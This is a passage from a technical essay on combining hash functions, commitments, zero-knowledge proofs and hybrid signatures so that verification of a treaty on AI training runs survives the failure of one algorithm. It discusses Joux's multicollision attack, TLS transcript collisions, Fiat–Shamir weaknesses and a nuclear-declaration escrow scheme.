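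| Does the property survive if one function has it? | Concatenation | XOR | Fischlin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision resistance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Message authentication (without the key, nobody can compute the hash of a new message) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pseudorandomness | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-wayness | No | No | Yes, for records of fixed length |
| Output from two 256-bit functions | 512 bits | 256 bits | 512 bits |

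### Joux's attack

A good 512-bit hash function should withstand about $2^{256}$ attempts to find a collision. Joux showed in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* (2004) that the concatenation of two independent 256-bit functions usually falls well short of this, although cryptographers had long assumed it would come close.

His attack exploits the way most hash functions process long messages. SHA-256 cuts a message into 64-byte blocks and keeps a 32-byte internal state, which starts at a fixed value $h_0$. For each block $B_i$ it computes a new state $h_i = f(h_{i-1}, B_i)$, and the state after the last block is the hash value. Against SHA-256 and SHA3-256 the attack runs as follows:

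1. Find two different blocks that take the state from $h_0$ to the same $h_1$. This is an ordinary collision search and takes about $2^{128}$ attempts.
2. Starting from $h_1$, find two different blocks that lead to the same $h_2$. The attacker can now choose either block at each of two positions, which gives four messages with the same state.
3. Continue until there are 128 pairs of blocks. Choosing one block from each pair gives $2^{128}$ different messages, each 8 kilobytes long, and all have the same SHA-256 value. The cost so far is $128 \times 2^{128} = 2^{135}$.
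4. Hash these messages with SHA3-256 until two of them match. That pair collides under both functions.

With exactly 128 pairs, step 4 succeeds about 40% of the time, and two extra pairs make success nearly certain. The step takes fewer than $2^{135}$ operations even if the attacker hashes every message from the beginning. The combined hash therefore has about 135 bits of collision security, only seven more than either function alone. A third 256-bit function would raise the work to about $2^{142}$ operations. The same method reduces the work of finding an input that produces a given combined value from the expected $2^{512}$ operations to about $2^{257}$.

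All of this is consistent with the robustness proof. If someone learned to find SHA-256 collisions in $2^{60}$ attempts from any starting state, the first three steps would take only $2^{67}$ attempts, but step 4 would still take $2^{128}$. Joux advises treating the combination as secure as the better of the two functions, but no more. In the terms used earlier, concatenation survives the failure of one function but adds little strength.

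The attack needs only one of the functions to be iterated in this way, and would work even if the other were a perfectly random function. It requires collisions in the iterated function's whole internal state. SHA3-256 has a 1,600-bit state and outputs only a small part of it, so the attacker starts with SHA-256. A pair such as SHA3-256 and SHA-512/256, a standard function that outputs half of a 512-bit state, would avoid the attack.

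Hoch and Shamir, in *Breaking the ICE*, later found similar multicollisions for functions that read each block several times. Leurent and Wang (2015), in *The Sum Can Be Weaker Than Each Part*, attacked the XOR of two iterated functions by controlling their internal states separately. The attacker prepares many reachable states for each function, then looks for a pair whose final outputs XOR to the target. Finding an input that produces a given $n$-bit value this way takes about $2^{5n/6}$ steps, or $2^{213}$ for 256-bit functions, while each function alone should require $2^{256}$. Dinur, in *New Attacks on the Concatenation and XOR Hash Combiners*, reduced this to $2^{2n/3}$, or about $2^{171}$.

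Dinur also attacked concatenation. Given one message, the attack finds another with the same combined value in as few as $2^{3n/4}$ steps, which is $2^{192}$ for 256-bit functions. But it is faster than exhaustive search, which takes $2^n$ steps, only for messages longer than $2^{2n/7}$ blocks. For $n = 256$ that is about $2^{73}$ blocks, and SHA-256 accepts at most $2^{55}$, so the attack does not threaten an archive hashed with SHA-256. *Generic Attacks on Hash Combiners* (Bao, Dinur and colleagues, 2019) merged and extended this work. These attacks are a stronger argument against XOR than against concatenation, because XOR can be weaker than its components even when both are sound.

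### MD5 and SHA-1 in TLS

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, relied on a hash combiner for years. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 used two older hash functions, MD5 with a 128-bit output and SHA-1 with a 160-bit output. They concatenated the two hashes for signatures and derived keys by XORing keyed functions built from MD5 and SHA-1. Both choices fit the table above, since signatures need collision resistance and derived keys must be pseudorandom.

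An ideal hash function with the combined 288-bit output would withstand about $2^{144}$ attempts to find a collision. Bhargavan and Leurent, in *Transcript Collision Attacks* (2016), a study better known as SLOTH, worked out the real figure. By then, finding an MD5 collision took about $2^{16}$ steps, or seconds on a desktop computer, and the best known attack on SHA-1 would have taken about $2^{61}$. In Joux's attack, the attacker can chain 64 SHA-1 collisions and then search the resulting $2^{64}$ messages for an MD5 collision:

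$$64 \times 2^{61} + 2^{64} \approx 2^{67}$$

The combination was thus 64 times as hard to attack as SHA-1 alone. Against **chosen-prefix collisions**, MD5 added practically nothing. Here the attacker starts from two given beginnings and looks for endings that make the hashes match. A prover would need such a collision to give an innocent log the same hash as a specific incriminating one. Finding one took $2^{39}$ steps for MD5 and $2^{77}$ for SHA-1. For the combination it also took about $2^{77}$, because after one chosen-prefix collision in SHA-1 the attacker can continue with ordinary collisions, which take fewer steps.

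Bhargavan and Leurent described how an attacker between a browser and a server could use a chosen-prefix collision to alter the opening messages of a TLS 1.1 connection. The hashes at both ends would match, and the browser and server would agree on a weak cipher that the attacker could break. The attack would take $2^{77}$ steps per connection, which was too many for Bhargavan and Leurent to demonstrate it, though they thought a powerful adversary might manage that much work.

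TLS 1.2 was easier to attack because its designers replaced the fixed pair with a negotiation, in which the client and server choose one hash function for signatures, and left MD5 among the options. The work needed to impersonate a client that signed with MD5 fell from $2^{77}$ to $2^{39}$. Bhargavan and Leurent carried out this attack against standard Java software, and finding the collision took one hour on a 48-core machine. In scans at the time, about 31% of the million most popular websites still supported MD5 signatures.

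So the two older versions, with their outdated combiner, resisted this attack better than their successor. This matters for any agreement that recognizes two hash functions, because a forger has to break the stronger function if every record must carry both hashes, but only the weaker one if each party may choose which to use.

TLS also shortened a value that the two ends exchange to confirm the connection, keeping only 96 bits. Some applications used this value to identify the connection, so a collision let an attacker pass off one connection as another. Finding a collision in 96 bits takes about $2^{48}$ attempts on average, even if the underlying hash functions are strong. Bhargavan and Leurent found one in 20 days with four graphics processors.

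### Shorter outputs

Cutting off bits is a crude way to shorten a combined hash, but more careful methods also have weaknesses. For example, if the prover hashes the 64-byte combined value again with a third function to get back to 32 bytes, anyone who can find suitable collisions in that function can defeat the whole construction, however good the first two functions are.

*On the impossibility of efficiently combining collision resistant hash functions* (Boneh and Boyen, 2006) proved that no secure combiner can have a shorter output than concatenation if it evaluates each function only once. *Non-Trivial Black-Box Combiners for Collision-Resistant Hash-Functions don't Exist* (Pietrzak, 2007) extended the result to combiners that call the functions many times.

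Pietrzak gives an informal argument based on how much information it takes to describe a collision. Describing a collision in a random 256-bit function takes about 256 bits, and describing collisions in two independent functions takes about 512. For a combiner with a 384-bit output, 384 bits are enough to describe a collision. That is too little information to reveal collisions in both components, so a combiner this short cannot have the efficient reduction that a robustness proof needs.

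The theorem is stronger than this sketch. Its formula implies that a combiner of two 256-bit functions that shortened the output from 512 to 384 bits would have to call them more than a billion times per record. An output of 256 bits would require at least $2^{62}$ calls. Pietrzak, in *Compression from Collisions, or why CRHF Combiners have a Long Output* (2008), then ruled out efficient combiners with noticeably shorter outputs, even if they use random choices and their security proofs may examine many collisions. A known construction saves a few bits, but its running time roughly doubles with each bit saved.

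These results cover black-box combiners that assume only collision resistance. Dodis, Ferguson and colleagues escape them with a stronger assumption, that one of the two functions behaves like a completely random function. Their motivating case resembles a treaty negotiation: a software company trusts one hash function, but its customer's government requires another. Their combiner outputs

$$H_1(M, Z_1) \oplus H_2(M, Z_2)$$

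where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are public random strings, called salts. The output is no longer than a single hash, and the combiner is secure even if an adversary designed $H_2$ with $H_1$ in mind. The parties must draw the salts after they have fixed both functions, or the designer could tailor $H_2$ to them. Dodis, Ferguson and colleagues proved that no combiner without such randomness can meet their definition.

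The original proof treated each hash function as a single random object, but real functions such as SHA-256 process a message block by block. Dodis, Goldin and Hall covered such functions in their 2025 sequel, also titled *Random Oracle Combiners*. Mennink and Preneel had already corrected a flaw in an earlier short combiner in *Breaking and Fixing Cryptophia's Short Combiner*.

Each salt must also be longer than the message, so a one-terabyte record would need two salts of more than a terabyte each. The parties could avoid this by using the combiner only inside a Merkle tree, where each node hashes 64 bytes and salts of a little over 80 bytes are enough. That would halve the size of the tree, but this hardly justifies a stronger assumption, because even a double-sized tree is small.

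### Merkle trees with two hash functions

The prover can use two hash functions, SHA-256 and SHA3-256, to protect the million or so segments of the training-run check. It can build one Merkle tree over the segments with each function and have the chips sign both roots together. Or it can build a single tree in which every node holds both hashes, each computed from all four hashes in the two nodes below.

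| | Two separate trees | One double-hashed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for all hashes | 134 megabytes | 134 megabytes |
| Hashes needed to open one segment | 1,280 bytes | 1,280 bytes |
| What the prover needs to swap a segment | A collision in each function, on unrelated inputs | One pair of inputs that collides in both functions |
| Cost of the attacks described below | About $2^{129}$ | About $2^{135}$ |

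Both designs need twice the storage of an ordinary tree, which is small compared with training records that may run to terabytes. In both, a segment is fixed as long as at least one of the functions is collision resistant. This holds only if the verifier rejects any segment that fails either check, because a verifier who accepted a segment on one valid path would be relying on the weaker function.

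The designs differ when an attacker can find collisions in both functions. Suppose the prover wants to show either a true segment $x$ or an innocent segment $x'$ at the same position. With separate trees, the prover can keep $x$ and $x'$ fixed and vary the neighboring hashes. In the SHA-256 tree, the prover searches for values $s$ and $s'$ such that $x$ with neighbor $s$ gives the same parent as $x'$ with neighbor $s'$. This takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. The prover then repeats the search in the SHA3-256 tree with different values, $t$ and $t'$. The total is about $2^{129}$ attempts, because the two collisions need not involve the same data.

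The invented neighbors do not belong to any real segment, so the prover would be caught if the verifier asked to open the one next to $x$. With 300 openings out of a million, the chance of that is about 0.03%.

In the double-hashed tree, both functions hash the same input at every node, so the prover needs one pair of inputs that collides under both. Joux's attack finds such a pair among the records in about $2^{135}$ steps. If the treaty parties chose two functions with large internal states, such as SHA3-256 and SHA-512/256, that attack would no longer work on the double-hashed tree. This choice would make no difference to separate trees, because the attack on them needs collisions only in the final 256-bit outputs.

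For now, $2^{129}$ and $2^{135}$ attempts are both infeasible. The gap could matter once both functions had weakened, though experience with MD5 and SHA-1 suggests it might then be small. Separate trees are easier to manage because each state can use its own software to check the tree built with its own function, and the parties can later add a tree with a newer function without rebuilding the others.

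## Combining commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The hash functions in a Merkle tree only have to resist collisions, but a commitment has to be both binding, to protect the verifier, and hiding, to protect the prover. The simplest ways to combine two commitment schemes give one state more protection and the other less.

In a **copy**, the prover commits to the same record under two schemes, and the verifier later requires both commitments to open to that record. The copy is binding if either scheme is, because the prover would have to change the record in both commitments. But a verifier who can read either commitment learns the record, so the copy is hiding only if both schemes are.

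The prover could instead **split** the record into two random shares, as in the encryption example, and commit to one share under each scheme. A verifier who breaks one scheme then sees only random bits, so the combined commitment is hiding if either scheme is. But it is binding only if both schemes are, because a prover who can change one share after committing to it can flip any bit of the record by flipping the same bit of that share.

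The verifier would therefore ask for the committed value to be copied into both schemes, and the prover would ask for it to be split between them. The combiner for two arbitrary schemes that goes through one-way functions is too slow to resolve this disagreement, and in 2007 Pietrzak listed finding an efficient one as an open problem. *Robust Combiners and Universal Constructions for Quantum Cryptography* gives a combiner for two quantum commitment schemes, but a treaty archive would then have to store quantum states.

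### Three shares on a line

A third scheme resolves the conflict. The method below uses Shamir's secret sharing, which Fehr surveys in *Reconstructing a Shared Secret in the Presence of Faulty Shares*. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The prover picks a random slope, say 3, and computes three points on the line $7 + 3x$:

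- At $x=1$ the value is 10.
- At $x=2$ it is 13, which leaves 2.
- At $x=3$ it is 16, which leaves 5.

The prover commits to 10 under scheme A, to 2 under scheme B and to 5 under scheme C. The prover opens the commitment by revealing all three shares. The verifier checks that they match the commitments and lie on one line, then reads the secret off at $x=0$.

If scheme A leaks, the verifier learns that the line passes through 10 at $x=1$. Exactly one such line exists for each of the 11 possible secrets. For example, $4 + 6x$ also passes through that point. Since the prover chose the slope at random, all 11 secrets remain equally likely.

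Suppose that scheme C is not binding and the prover wants to change the 7 to a 4. The shares 10 and 2 are fixed, and two points determine a line, so the only third share that passes the check is the original 5. The check must cover all three shares. If the verifier looked only at the shares under A and C, the prover could reopen the third share as 0. The shares 10 and 0 lie on $4 + 6x$, so the verifier would read 4. Checking the second share would reveal the change, because that line has the value 5 at $x=2$, where the prover committed to 2.

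For real records, the prover would use a large prime instead of 11. Pietrzak describes an older (2,3) combiner that splits the record between each pair of schemes and requires six commitments, compared with three for the line method.

| Construction | Binding if | Hiding if |
|---|---|---|
| Copy under two schemes | 1 of 2 is binding | 2 of 2 are hiding |
| Split over two schemes | 2 of 2 are binding | 1 of 2 is hiding |
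| Points on a line, three schemes | 2 of 3 are binding | 2 of 3 are hiding |

Hiding failures and binding failures count separately. If scheme A is not hiding and scheme C is not binding, the combined commitment is still both hiding and binding, even though only scheme B is fully secure. *Robuster Combiners for Oblivious Transfer* counts failures in oblivious transfer the same way.

This arrangement suits two states that distrust each other. Suppose the prover nominates A, the verifier nominates C, and both accept B as neutral. The prover needs two of the schemes to be hiding and can rely on A and B, while the verifier needs two to be binding and can rely on B and C. Neither has to trust the scheme its rival nominated, but the arrangement works only if they agree on B.

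### Hiding that needs no assumption

The states don't need a neutral scheme if they choose commitments that stay secret regardless of anyone's computing power. In a **perfectly hiding** scheme, each commitment is equally likely to contain any possible record, so even unlimited computing power reveals nothing about the record inside. **Statistically hiding** schemes are slightly weaker. *Finding Collisions in Interactive Protocols* (2021) defines them as schemes in which what the receiver sees has almost exactly the same distribution for any two secrets, whatever the receiver does.

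No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. A perfectly hiding commitment could contain any record, so a way to open it as any record must exist, and binding can only mean that nobody can find ways to open it as two different records. But perfectly hiding schemes are easy to combine, because committing to the same record under two of them reveals nothing about it, and the pair of commitments is binding if either scheme is.

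Pedersen's scheme of 1991 is the standard example. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q = kP$, where nobody knows $k$. To commit to a number $m$, the prover picks a random $r$ and publishes

$$C = mP + rQ = (m + kr)P$$

In a toy group with 11 elements and $k = 4$, choosing $m = 7$ and $r = 2$ gives $7 + 8 = 15$, which is 4 modulo 11, so $C = 4P$. Choosing $m = 3$ and $r = 3$ also gives 15. For each value of $m$, exactly one $r$ produces the same $C$, so $C$ contains no information about $m$. Finding a second opening amounts to finding $k$, which is a discrete logarithm. A large quantum computer would let the prover open old Pedersen commitments to any value, but it would not help the verifier read them. The states must make sure that the prover does not know $k$ from the start, for example by deriving $Q$ from the hash of an agreed sentence.

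The simple hash commitment $H(r \,\|\, m)$ is not unconditionally hiding. If $r$ and the hash value both have 256 bits, a computer with unlimited computing power could try every $r$ with every candidate record. If the hash function behaves randomly, more than a third of the wrong candidates would have no matching $r$, so the computer could rule them out.

A longer $r$ helps. Applebaum and Kachlon (2025), in *How to Share an NP Statement or Combiners for Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, cite statistically hiding schemes that need only a collision-resistant hash function. One such design works as follows:

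1. The prover picks a random $r$ of 1,024 bits and publishes $H(r)$, which has 256 bits.
2. The prover picks a random function $u$ from a simple family, called universal hash functions, that compress $r$ to 256 well-mixed bits.
3. The prover publishes $u$ and $m \oplus u(r)$, where $m$ is the record or, if the record is long, its hash.

Since $H(r)$ reveals at most 256 of the 1,024 random bits, $u(r)$ is so close to uniformly random that it hides $m$ from any computer. To change $m$ later, the prover would need to find a collision, either a different $r$ with the same hash or another record with the same hash.

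A prover could make one such commitment with SHA-256 and another with SHA3-256, or combine a hash-based commitment with Pedersen's. The record would stay secret even if both algorithms were broken, provided $r$ was random, and the prover would be unable to change it as long as at least one algorithm remained secure.

### Two proofs of the same statement

Zero-knowledge proofs raise the same conflict, since soundness protects the verifier and zero knowledge protects the prover. If the verifier demands proofs of the same statement in two different proof systems, a lying prover has to forge both, but a leak in either one exposes the records.

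*Simultaneous Amplification* (Goyal, Jain and Sahai, 2019) calculates this trade-off for a single imperfect system used $n$ times. If $\delta_s$ is the chance of forgery and $\delta_z$ is the leakage, repetition changes them to roughly $\delta_s^n$ and $1-(1-\delta_z)^n$. With both at 10%, three proofs would reduce the chance of forgery to 0.1% and raise the leakage to 27%.

Splitting is harder for proofs than for commitments. The prover might try to divide a training log into random shares and prove something about each share with a different system. But a share of a true log and a share of a false one look alike, so no statement about one share alone can separate them. Applebaum and Kachlon's solution, for two systems, has the prover act out a conversation:

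1. The prover splits the log into two shares and gives each to an imaginary party.
2. In its own memory, it runs a protocol in which the two parties jointly check the log, for instance against a compute cap, without showing each other their shares.
3. It commits to every bit of the transcript.
4. With the first proof system it proves that party 1 followed the protocol and ended with the answer "true", and with the second it proves the same for party 2.

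If the first system leaks, the verifier sees only what party 1 saw, which reveals nothing about the log. If both systems are sound, the proofs show that both parties followed the protocol, so its answer is correct. This construction is the counterpart of the split commitment.

Applebaum and Kachlon extended the idea to $n$ systems. Their combination is secure if the number of sound systems plus the number of zero-knowledge systems is greater than $n$, which is also the condition in all three rows of the table above. Three systems are therefore enough if two of them are secure. However, each proof covers a larger statement than the original, by a factor that grows with the number of systems and the security level.

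Goyal and colleagues had introduced this kind of splitting to strengthen weak proof systems, but that application turned out to be flawed. A weak system's failures may depend on the secret it is meant to protect, so they cannot be treated as independent. Applebaum and Kachlon's combiner avoids this problem because it assumes that some of the systems are fully secure.

### Pairing-based and hash-based systems

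Two families of proof systems would be natural candidates for a combination.

Pairing-based systems use elliptic curves with an extra operation, the pairing, that lets a verifier check a multiplication between numbers hidden in curve points. In hash-based systems, the prover encodes the steps of the computation, puts them into a Merkle tree, and opens the tree at a few random positions.

| | Pairing-based, such as Groth's 2016 system | Hash-based |
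|---|---|---|
| Proof size | About 200 bytes | Often 100 kilobytes or more |
| Setup | Someone must generate public values from a secret and delete it | None beyond choosing a hash function |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | The prover can forge proofs | No known serious attack |
| Secrecy | Unconditional if the setup is correct | Usually depends on the hash function |

Requiring one proof of each kind would protect a treaty against false statements if either elliptic curves or the hash function failed. The prover's secrecy would depend on the hash-based proof, unless that proof used statistically hiding commitments. A prover who could find collisions might also alter the committed records and prove a true statement about the altered version, so the commitments need two components as well.

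The setup is also a political problem, because whoever keeps the secret can forge proofs. Applebaum and Kachlon show how to use setup values that several authorities publish separately, without needing to communicate or even know of each other. The system is secure if a majority of the authorities are honest. Two rival states alone can't guarantee an honest majority, so they would again need a third party.

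### What proofs about AI models cost

Requiring two proofs would roughly double the computation needed for proving, which is already high. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a 64-token response by GPT-2, a small and old language model, took 147.7 seconds on a 192-core machine that computed the response in under a tenth of a second. The paper's own method, which proves parts of the model in parallel, was up to 6.84 times faster, but proving still took at least 200 times as long as computing the response.

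*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an established system took 388 seconds to prove one response of Llama-2-7B. The paper's alternative commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only the values along a path through the network. This is a spot check, like re-running segments, and it reveals the weights on that path to the verifier.

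Training is much harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an old image network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Fine-tuning that adjusts only small added matrices is easier to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in 0.2 seconds.

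Liang and colleagues examine the finished model instead of the training process. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot adapt the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion.

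Such a proof does not show how much computation went into the model, so it would not verify a compute cap. To verify a cap, the prover in the training-run check could prove that the entries in its committed log add up to less than the cap. Adding a million numbers takes little computation, and so does proving the sum. The chip signatures and the re-run segments would still be needed to check that the entries are true.

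The proofs also concern a slightly different model from the real one. AI chips use floating-point numbers and round at every step, while most proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic. Liang and colleagues therefore prove statements about a copy of the model with rounded weights. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead lets both sides calculate approximately. Its verifier accepts a result within a small distance of the exact answer and almost always rejects one beyond a larger distance.

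### Fiat–Shamir as a shared weakness

Most pairing-based and hash-based systems share a component, which makes them less diverse than they look. In their original form, these proofs have the verifier ask the prover a series of random questions, such as whether two polynomials agree at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so a random point chosen from $2^{128}$ possibilities almost certainly exposes a lie. But a prover who knew in advance that the point would be 5 could add $x - 5$ to the true polynomial and pass, because $x - 5$ is zero at that point.

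The **Fiat–Shamir method** lets a prover produce a proof without exchanging messages with the verifier. The prover computes each of the verifier's questions itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, so changing an answer to suit a question also changes the question. The proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time, which is convenient for a treaty archive. Groth's 2016 system doesn't need the method because its random point is hidden in the setup, but many other pairing-based systems and practically all hash-based ones do.

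The usual security proof for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function as a completely random function, which no real hash function is. Cryptographers had long known of protocols for which Fiat–Shamir fails with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, January 2025) showed a failure in a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer. According to Sanjaya and colleagues, modern systems use GKR for machine learning.

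The attacker needs influence over the program whose output is to be proved. For any program and any false output, Khovratovich and colleagues can write another program that computes the same function, and a proof that it gave the false output, which the verifier accepts. The attack works for every hash function and exploits a program's ability to calculate the hash function that generates the questions.

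Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, wrote in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that he did not expect practical attacks to follow, because the programs involved are still highly contrived. That is reassuring for a company that proves its own ordinary software, but the prover in a treaty may be a government with good cryptographers and a reason to contrive a program. Testing would not expose such a program, since it gives the right output for every input. Its hash function would not look suspicious either, because any program that reads records from a Merkle tree has to contain one.

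Requiring two proofs is not a reliable defense if both systems use Fiat–Shamir. The attack does not depend on a flaw in a particular hash function, and the result does not rule out a program prepared for both systems at once. It would be safer to let the verifier write the program, or to have both states agree on its text line by line. Mistakes in applying Fiat–Shamir are a more ordinary danger. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) reports such mistakes in implementations of several modern systems.

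A treaty can also do without Fiat–Shamir because, unlike most users of these proofs, it has a verifier who can question the prover in person. Das and colleagues reduce the exchange to one message in each direction, with questions in a form that the prover can answer but not read. However, the record convinces only the verifier who asked the questions. Other treaty members, or a later arbitrator, would have to trust that the verifier did not give the prover the questions in advance.

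### A nuclear declaration in escrow

Commitments form the core of one detailed treaty proposal. Glaser and Philippe explored their use for limits on warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). Philippe, Glaser and Felten then designed a scheme for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear and missile sites before making concessions, but North Korea feared that the list would serve as a target list if the talks collapsed.

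In the proposal, North Korea would commit to the complete list at the outset and reveal it piece by piece:

1. A grid with a spacing of about one mile covers the country and has 151,200 points. Every point gets its own leaf in a Merkle tree.
2. Each leaf holds a commitment, either to the details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. Philippe and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 100 to 200 of them would hold sites.
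3. North Korea hands over only the root, which fits on a slip of paper.
4. As the talks progress, it opens one leaf at a time, and inspectors visit the site. The entries are nested, so North Korea can reveal a location first and the number of warheads there later.
5. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the grid point and North Korea opens that leaf. If the leaf says "nothing", inspectors go and look.

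The last step gives North Korea a reason to declare everything, because an omission would be on record before anyone asked about it.

Philippe and colleagues suggest that the two states each nominate a hash function and join the functions with a combiner like that of Fischlin and colleagues. This would protect binding well, but secrecy is less certain because the combiner preserves one-wayness, which only prevents an attacker from recovering an entire entry. A one-way function may still reveal part of its input, and a missile site's coordinates alone would be enough to compromise secrecy. Committing to each entry twice, with one statistically hiding commitment built on each state's function, would protect both binding and secrecy.

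The states also need these properties for different lengths of time. The United States needs binding until North Korea has opened the last leaf and any dispute about it is over. If one of the hash functions weakens before then, North Korea can commit again with a better one. North Korea needs hiding for as long as the sites matter, even if the treaty fails after a year. By then the United States would hold the root and, for every leaf opened, 18 neighboring hashes, including the commitment for an adjacent grid point, and no later agreement could ensure that it deleted every copy.

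In the training-run check, too, the verifier needs binding until the last dispute about a run is settled, while the prover needs hiding for as long as its weights and data are worth stealing, even if the agreement has ended. Commitments that hide unconditionally, with the combiner used to protect binding, would serve both states well.

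## Hybrid signatures

In the training-run check, the chips sign the commitments because a commitment fixes a record but does not show who made it. With a hybrid signature, each chip signs with two algorithms, and the verifier accepts a record only if both signatures are valid.

### Why a forger has to break both

A signature scheme is **unforgeable** if no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature on a message the key's owner never signed. This must hold even if the attacker knows the public key and can have the owner sign any other messages the attacker chooses.

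Bindel, Herath and colleagues (2017), in *Transitioning to a Quantum-Resistant Public Key Infrastructure*, proved that a pair of signatures is unforgeable if either scheme is. The reduction resembles the one for split messages. An analyst trying to break scheme 1 generates the scheme 2 keys and runs a forger against the pair. Whenever the forger requests a signature, the analyst gets the first half from the owner of the scheme 1 key and computes the second half. If the forger then returns a new message with two valid signatures, the first is a forgery in scheme 1. The same argument applies to scheme 2, so the pair is at least as hard to forge as the stronger of the two schemes.

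Bindel and colleagues also distinguish attackers by when they get a quantum computer. Their "future quantum" attacker has only ordinary computers while the owner is still signing, and a quantum computer afterwards. This fits a treaty well, because the chips may retire in 2032 and the dispute may start in 2050. Some schemes resist today's attackers but fail against this one, such as an artificial scheme whose public key includes the private key encrypted with RSA. The proof covers these attackers too, so the hybrid withstands them if at least one component does.

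### Strong unforgeability

An attacker who cannot sign new messages may still be able to produce a second signature on an old one. A scheme that prevents both is **strongly unforgeable**. ECDSA, the most common elliptic-curve scheme, is not strongly unforgeable. Its signature is a pair of numbers $(r, s)$, and if $(r, s)$ is valid, so is $(r, n-s)$, where $n$ is the number of elements in the group. In a toy group with 11 elements, anyone can turn the signature $(4, 2)$ into $(4, 9)$.

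The text stays the same, so this is often harmless. But an archive that identified each entry by a hash of the record and its signature could end up with two entries for one training run. It would be better to identify entries by the record alone.

If a hybrid signature is just two signatures side by side, changing either one changes the pair, so the pair is strongly unforgeable only if both schemes are. This rules out ECDSA, which is not strongly unforgeable. Ed25519, another elliptic-curve scheme, is strongly unforgeable, but a pair that uses it would lose the property if Ed25519 were broken.

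Nesting the signatures preserves the strong unforgeability of the outer scheme, but not that of the inner one. The chip signs the record $m$ with the first algorithm to get $\sigma_1$, then signs $m$ and $\sigma_1$ together with the second. Anyone who alters $\sigma_1$ therefore invalidates the outer signature. The result is also unforgeable in the ordinary sense if either scheme is. The outer signature must cover the record as well as $\sigma_1$. If it covered only $\sigma_1$, and someone broke the first scheme badly enough to find another record for which $\sigma_1$ is valid, the old outer signature would be valid for that record too.

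### Stripping

The proof assumes that every verifier checks both signatures. This assumption would fail if, for example, the treaty's older chips sign with ECDSA alone, the newer ones sign with ECDSA and ML-DSA, and one inspection office still runs software that can verify only ECDSA.

1. A new chip signs a record with both algorithms.
2. An attacker deletes the ML-DSA signature.
3. He sends the record and the ECDSA signature to the old office.
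4. The office checks the ECDSA signature, finds it valid and accepts the record.

The signature is genuine, but the office now mistakes the record for one from an older chip, to which different rules may apply. The office also relies on ECDSA alone, so an attacker with a quantum computer could send it records that no chip signed. TLS 1.2 had the same weakness, which let an attacker choose the weaker of two hash functions.

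Bindel, Hale and colleagues, in *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, conclude that backward compatibility and hybrid security exclude each other at any verifier that skips a signature. They also describe two grades of protection against stripping, which Bindel and Hale had distinguished in 2023:

- **Weak non-separability:** a stripped signature may still verify, but it leaves evidence that a second signature existed.
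- **Strong non-separability:** a stripped signature fails verification.

Adding a label to the message gives weak non-separability. If both algorithms sign the words "hybrid record" followed by $m$, neither signature is valid for $m$ alone. An attacker can still remove one signature and present the whole labeled string as the message, and the other signature will verify. Only a verifier who reads the label and knows what it means will notice that a signature is missing.

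For the strong form, designers can fuse two Fiat–Shamir schemes, such as Ed25519 and ML-DSA. In each scheme, the signer makes a random commitment, hashes it with the message to get a challenge, and computes a response. A fused signature has two responses but only one challenge, the hash of both commitments and the message. Software for either scheme alone would hash only one commitment, get a different challenge and reject the signature. *Compact, Efficient and Non-Separable Hybrid Signatures* (Devevey, Guerreau and Roméas, 2026) similarly adapts the Fiat–Shamir method, with a security definition that also covers attackers who recombine parts of different hybrid signatures.

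However, fusing means rewriting the code of both algorithms, and the result may need new approval. With side-by-side signatures, each state can run its own certified software unchanged. NIST already accepts such a pair in validated products if it has approved at least one of the two algorithms, so the other could be foreign. For two governments that don't trust each other's code, I expect running their own software unchanged to matter more than strong non-separability, since they can deal with stripping in other ways.

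### Composite ML-DSA

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has specified a hybrid that software can treat as a single algorithm. Composite ML-DSA joins ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme and has one public key, one signature and one name for each pair. Both algorithms sign the same string, which has roughly this form:

$$M' = \text{prefix}\,\|\,\text{label}\,\|\,\text{context}\,\|\,H(M)$$

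An early IETF draft, *Composite ML-DSA* (2024), already used a label naming the pair of algorithms to bind the two signatures to their combination. If an attacker strips the ML-DSA signature and presents the record $M$ with the ECDSA signature, the check fails because that signature covers $M'$, which contains the label and a hash of $M$. The attacker can present $M'$ instead, but a verifier who expects a training log will receive a label and a hash value.

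Labels don't stop an attacker who has broken ECDSA, because he can sign an unlabeled record with the recovered key. The specification therefore also forbids using a component key outside its pair. A verifier who follows this rule won't accept the ECDSA key on its own, and so rejects the attacker's signature. Bindel, Hale and colleagues caution that the rule is a policy and gives no cryptographic assurance, since one careless verifier can defeat it. The rule would be easier to enforce under a treaty than on the open internet, because a single register of chip keys could list each pair as one entry.

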